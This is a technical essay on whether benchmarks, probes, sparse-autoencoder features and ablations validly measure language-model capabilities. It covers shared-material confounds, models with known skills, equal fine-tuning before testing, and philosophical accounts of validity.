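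None of these studies reports a convergent correlation across models, and Sadeghi and Becker's three models are too few to estimate one. Their best truthfulness probes had nearly identical AUCs of 0.960, 0.961 and 0.968, while the effect of steering with the mean difference was 0.33 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. The steering effects are not strictly comparable, because the limit on side effects was stricter for Llama. A study across models would need the same limit for every model.

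## If the methods agree, is it the capability they agree about?

Researchers often build a benchmark, a probe, a set of sparse-autoencoder features and an ablation from the same questions and the same answer key. The scores may then agree because of a shared flaw rather than the capability.

### What the methods can share

The main ingredients are the test items, the labels (the answers researchers mark as correct), the answer format and the output used to score an ablation.

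| Pair of methods | What they may share | How they could agree for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and probe | Items, labels | Both reward a shortcut or repeat a mistake in the answer key |
| Benchmark and features | Items, and the labels used to choose features | The chosen features track the same shortcut |
| Benchmark and ablation | Items, answer format, accuracy before ablation | A lucky run raises both scores |
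| Probe and features | Items, labels, activations, type of classifier | Some models' activations are easier for any linear classifier to read |
| Probe and ablation | The examples used to train the probe and choose the parts | Both pick up something else that distinguishes the examples |
| Features and ablation | The features themselves, if the researcher ablates them | A poor autoencoder lowers both scores |

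Sharing within one capability is the main problem, because it raises only the convergent correlation.

The accuracy before ablation is an example. Suppose that every model has an 80 percent chance of answering each arithmetic question correctly, and a 60 percent chance after the ablation. The models don't differ, so their scores shouldn't correlate. But on a test of 100 questions, some models will do better than 80 percent by luck. If the researcher uses the same run as the benchmark score and as the starting point for the drop, that luck raises both:

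expected correlation = 16 / √(16 × (16 + 24)) = 0.63

Here 16 and 24 are the variances of accuracy before and after the ablation, in squared percentage points, and luck in one run is unrelated to luck in the other. A model's luck in arithmetic doesn't raise its geography score, so this correlation would also look like evidence of discriminant validity. Measuring the starting accuracy again on different questions removes the problem.

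In real data, answer format has a large effect on how closely benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues took benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, or free answers scored by another language model. They used a regression to predict how closely each pair agreed. The coefficient was 0.275 for having the same format and 0.138 for having the same concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. Concept and format partly coincide in this sample, so the regression can't separate their effects cleanly. But one multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer refusal tests.

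### How a probe inherits a benchmark's flaw

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and in each one a model sees a sum with a proposed answer, such as 37 + 48 = 86, and must judge whether the answer is right. Half of the proposed answers are right. The benchmark's author made the other 50 by raising or lowering the correct answer by a small number, which was odd in 45 cases. A model can reject 86 without adding, because an odd number plus an even number is always odd. A model that makes only this odd-or-even check will get 95 questions right.

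A probe trained on more questions by the same author can learn the same shortcut and also score about 95 percent. If the wrong answers were all off by 10, the shortcut would accept every answer, and both scores would drop to 50 percent.

This flaw could produce an excellent matrix. Models that keep track of odd and even numbers would do well on both the arithmetic benchmark and the arithmetic probe, but the shortcut wouldn't help with geography. The convergent correlation would be high and the cross correlations low, although neither score measured addition. Testing the probe on held-out questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because those questions have the same flaw.

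Mistakes in the answer key can also make a probe look better than the model. Suppose a benchmark of 100 sums includes 10 that mix addition and multiplication, and the key marks the right answers to those 10 as wrong. A model that calculates perfectly would score 90 percent. A probe trained on labels with the same mistake could learn to classify answers to mixed sums as wrong and score 100 percent. A researcher might conclude that the model is more capable than its answers show, when the probe has only learned the mistake in the key. Random mistakes in the key are less dangerous because a probe can't predict them on new questions.

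### The benchmark as a doubtful standard

Researchers usually validate a probe by comparing it with a benchmark, which assumes that the benchmark is valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers support that assumption, using reviews by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

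| What the articles did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |

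A benchmark may be valid even if its designers presented no evidence of validity. But the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as designers suggesting that their test captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52.

Reusing data matters for the matrix because two benchmarks with different names may share some questions. It can also narrow what a benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which uses numbers that students can handle without a calculator. A model's score therefore doesn't show how well it would do with larger numbers. A probe trained on AIME questions would have the same limitation, and its results might still agree very well with the benchmark scores.

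Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similarly doubtful standard. In their example, psychologists check a drawing test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better evidence of rigidity than the drawing test. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, we can infer that they have something in common, but not that the tests should be judged against the ratings.

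A new measure can replace the standard that researchers used to validate it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and thermometers were credible partly because their readings roughly matched what people felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent between observers and revealed regularities that touch could not, such as stable melting points. Physicists also developed a theory that explained why mercury expands when heated. A probe could replace a benchmark in the same way, but it would have to do more than match the benchmark, for instance by better predicting a model's performance on new kinds of arithmetic.

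### Judging methods without a standard

The matrix doesn't require anyone to choose a standard in advance. With three methods that share nothing except the capability, researchers can even estimate how much of each score's variance comes from it. For the benchmark, the formula is:

capability's share = r(benchmark, probe) × r(benchmark, ablation) / r(probe, ablation)

Suppose the benchmark correlates 0.30 with the probe and 0.20 with the ablation, and the probe and the ablation correlate 0.50 with each other. The table gives the estimates, and what they would be if 0.30 of that 0.50 came from examples the probe and the ablation shared.

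| Method | Share, if nothing else is in common | Share, after removing the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Ablation | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Both columns use the same observed correlations, but the benchmark looks like the worst of the three measures in the first and as good as the probe in the second. So majority agreement is a poor guide when two of the methods share materials. Even the estimate for independent methods is only the share due to something they have in common, which could be model size rather than the capability.

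A correlation matrix can still show researchers which tests to examine. Desai and colleagues compared how strongly, in absolute value, individual benchmarks correlated with benchmarks of the same concept and with benchmarks of another concept. DecodingTrust-Fair, a test of bias, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.14 (95 percent interval, 0.05 to 0.24). Reading the test suggested that a model that knows more about real inequality may score worse. The test asks the model to use attributes such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and penalizes different predictions for different groups.

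The correlations alone could not have provided that explanation. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test, in the theory of what they measure, or in an experiment that tested the theory badly. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, suggests that researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. This is reasonable advice for a matrix made only of benchmarks, but it is less helpful when the other methods are probes, features and ablations, which are hardly better established.

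### Separate items and labels

The most direct remedy is to give each method its own materials. For arithmetic, one team could write free-answer questions for the benchmark, while another wrote statements for training the probe and labeled them with a calculator. The researchers would use a third set of questions to choose the features and a fourth to choose the parts to ablate. They would then measure the damage from ablation on a fifth set with a different answer format.

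The sets of questions need different authors, templates or sources, because dividing one large set at random would leave the odd-and-even flaw in every part. The sets should still cover the same range of arithmetic, or the methods might disagree because one tests addition and another fractions.

Researchers could also measure how much the shared materials matter by training two probes for every model, one on questions like the benchmark's and the other on independent questions. If their correlations with the benchmark were 0.60 and 0.35 respectively, much of the first probe's apparent validity would depend on the shared materials. If the correlations were about equal, shared flaws would be a less likely explanation for the agreement.

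### Models with known skills

When two methods disagree, a correlation can't show which is wrong, but testing them on models with known skills sometimes can. Psychologists use the same approach with people. Cronbach and Meehl describe validating a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing churchgoers with other people. If the two groups had scored the same, the scale would have been in serious doubt. But researchers should expect some overlap, because going to church isn't the same as having a favorable attitude to it.

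Language models allow a better version of this test because researchers can create the difference themselves. They could invent an operation that no model has learned from ordinary text, such as doubling the first number and adding the second. They would then train some copies of a model on correct answers and others on the same questions with shuffled answers. Both training sets would contain the same words and format, but only the first would contain a rule to learn.

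Dell and Rambachan (2026), in their lecture *Construct Validity*, express the known-groups requirement as a minimum difference in standard deviations:

difference = (average of trained models − average of controls) / standard deviation of all scores

Suppose the benchmark averages 0.85 for the trained models and 0.55 for the controls, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The groups then differ by 1.9 standard deviations. If the probe averages 0.90 for the trained models and 0.86 for the controls, with a standard deviation of 0.08, they differ by 0.5. With a required minimum of 1, the benchmark would pass and the probe would fail. The probe may be calculating the answer itself from numbers that both groups represent. Two rows of an ordinary matrix could show that the methods disagreed, but not that the probe was at fault.

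The researchers should also check what the training taught the model. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's thinking and coaching that improves only test-taking. A language model may similarly learn the operation in general or memorize patterns in the training questions, so the researchers should test it with larger numbers and different wording. They should also repeat the experiment with several unrelated base models.

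A third group could learn the operation and then learn to give wrong answers. Its benchmark scores would be low, but its probe scores might stay high. If a few training examples restored the correct answers, the skill was probably still there. This group would help distinguish measures of ability from measures of the tendency to use it.

Researchers have used models with known mechanisms to check circuit methods, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Checking all four methods this way would be more useful than adding another set of correlated benchmarks. However, small models trained on narrow skills may have simpler mechanisms than large general models.

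### Scores after equal fine-tuning

Models differ in how many questions like the benchmark's they saw during training, so a benchmark score partly reflects preparation for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference by fine-tuning every model on the benchmark's training data before testing it. They did this for 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models.

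They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau:

tau = (model pairs in the same order − model pairs in the opposite order) / all model pairs

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks on average put 76 percent of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88 percent afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of 276 benchmark pairs.

| | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
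|---|---|---|
| Average tau, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau within a category | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average tau between categories | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Variance captured by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

The category averages weight all six categories equally, and all pairs of categories equally. The categories include mathematics, medicine and language understanding. Fine-tuning increased convergence but barely changed discriminant validity overall. Before fine-tuning, benchmarks in the same category agreed only 0.05 more than benchmarks in different categories, and afterwards they agreed 0.04 more.

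Mathematics looked like a distinct ability only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other and averaged 0.57 with other categories. Afterward, these figures were 0.84 and 0.72. For the two benchmarks of physics, biology and chemistry, the lead over the between-category average shrank from 0.09 to 0.03. Each of these results rests on a single pair of benchmarks.

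Zhang and colleagues conclude that unequal preparation creates artificial differences between rankings, and that fine-tuning reveals a single dominant factor, which they call model potential. Fine-tuning probably didn't create this factor. Before any fine-tuning, the base models' rankings on predicting recent general text already agreed with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78, compared with 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

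But fine-tuning may also remove differences that the matrix is supposed to detect. A model that learned more medicine in its original training really is better at medicine, and fine-tuning every model on the same medical material reduces that advantage. Capability before fine-tuning and potential after it are different constructs, so researchers have to decide which one they want to measure.

The method also can't repair a flawed benchmark. Fine-tuning on the sums described earlier would teach every model the odd-and-even shortcut. As a compromise, the researchers could fine-tune all the models on the answer format with unrelated content, then test them on separate arithmetic questions. This would reduce differences in familiarity with the format without teaching arithmetic. They would also have to take the probe, feature and ablation scores from the same fine-tuned copies, because fine-tuning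 changes a model's activations.

### What does agreement prove?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what follows from the methods' agreement, even if the methods share no materials. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) takes the realist position that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A realist can argue that methods as different as a benchmark and an ablation are unlikely to agree by coincidence, so some real property of the models is probably responsible.

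This argument supports a common cause, but that cause needn't be the capability named in the matrix. Borsboom and colleagues themselves don't treat correlation as enough for validity. A further problem, according to Freiesleben, is that nobody has a clear account of what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal property. He accepts that interpretability research has found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but considers the evidence for complex capabilities fragmentary. Realism is therefore easier to defend for addition than for reasoning in general.

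An instrumentalist treats the scores as tools for prediction and avoids the question of what exists. If the arithmetic probe predicts arithmetic performance in similar models, it is useful whether or not "arithmetic" names anything inside them. The weakness is that people want to predict performance on tasks for which nobody has calculated a correlation. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counselors, who often have to forecast behavior in new situations and therefore need a more general idea of what the test measures.

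In their own view, the nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of tested relations among constructs and between constructs and observations. Physicists measure the sun and a jar of gas in completely different ways, but they say both have a temperature because one theory links the two measurements. A probe and a benchmark could likewise measure the same capability if a well-tested theory connected them.

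Freiesleben recommends this account for language models. Before designing benchmarks, researchers would write down how reasoning should relate to particular tasks and to other capabilities. He takes his example from a theory of human abilities, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. He acknowledges that these relations may differ in language models.

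The three readings lead to different conclusions about the invented study of 32 models, in which the measures of subject-verb agreement passed the main comparisons and the recall probe failed.

| Reading | Subject-verb agreement passes | Recall fails |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | A real property may cause both scores, if other common causes are unlikely | There may be no single property, or other causes may dominate one of the scores |
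| Instrumentalist | The probe can help predict the benchmark in similar models | The probe predicts recall weakly, and arithmetic almost as well |
| Nomological | The result supports both the measures and the theory that predicted it | Researchers revise a measure or the theory, then test the revision on new data |

A failing matrix doesn't refute realism about capabilities. Freiesleben argues that if capabilities are real causes, they should produce correlations, so agreement is at least necessary for a capability to be real. That is slightly too strong, because two valid measures may not correlate at all if every model scores near the maximum. Cronbach and Meehl also describe an exception in which a second attribute raises one score and lowers the other, which can hide the influence of the attribute the scores share.

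The nomological account has the opposite weakness, because researchers can rescue almost any result by revising the theory. Suppose they predicted that recall and arithmetic would be nearly unrelated, then decided after seeing the data that arithmetic depends on recalled facts. This might be right, but it changes what they mean by arithmetic. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require researchers to test the revised theory on new data. Dell and Rambachan add that a few well-measured relations are more informative than a dense network of poorly justified ones, and that some of the measures should be well accepted and use a different method.

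The choice between these readings matters most when someone acts on a score. Suppose a developer trains a model to raise its arithmetic probe score. If arithmetic ability causes the score, improving the ability should raise the score, but raising the score directly needn't improve the ability, just as holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the room. An instrumentalist who has tested only ordinary models has little basis for predictions about this one. The nomological account gives a prediction only if its network includes a tested relation between this kind of training and arithmetic. Dell and Rambachan similarly warn that social measurements may lose their validity once people use them to make decisions and others adapt.

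The nomological reading seems the most reasonable for most current evidence. It uses correlations without treating them as proof of an internal cause, and it requires more than prediction within one dataset. For a narrow skill such as an invented arithmetic operation, though, researchers can test the realist's claim directly by giving models the skill and checking whether all four scores rise.

### What a causal claim still needs

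The result of an ablation supports a particular causal explanation only under certain assumptions, even though the researcher changes the model and observes the effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call these identification assumptions and argue that researchers often report a successful test instead of stating them.

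| Method | Evidence researchers report | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations between inputs | The output changes | Whether the effect runs only through the proposed circuit |
| Steering with a feature | The behavior changes | Whether the feature is a basic unit of the model or one of many possible descriptions |
| Probing with ablation | Performance falls | Whether the ablation removed all of the relevant information, and whether that information sits in one place |

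Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six of the ten discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would hardly include one. In the same sample, 19 to 26 papers seemed to treat a successful test as enough for a causal claim, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders.

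Their proposed remedy is still sensible. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test them where possible and explain what would follow if they were false. For the claim that arithmetic ability causes the agreement between all four methods, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | A test that could count against it | What remains if it fails |
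|---|---|---|
| The methods share no flaw specific to arithmetic | Convergent correlations fall when each method has its own items and labels | Agreement about those materials |
| No other property explains the correlations | They disappear among models of similar size and training | Evidence of a common cause, but not of arithmetic ability |
| The ablation affects arithmetic and not the answer format | The damage disappears when the model answers in another format | Evidence about producing that kind of answer |
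| Changing arithmetic ability changes every score | One score stays the same in models newly trained in arithmetic | A causal claim about the other methods only |

The last test is closest to the definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues propose, because it changes the attribute and checks whether the measurements change too. It needs a control group of models trained for just as long on something else. Without one, a rise in all the scores might only reflect a general improvement from the extra training.
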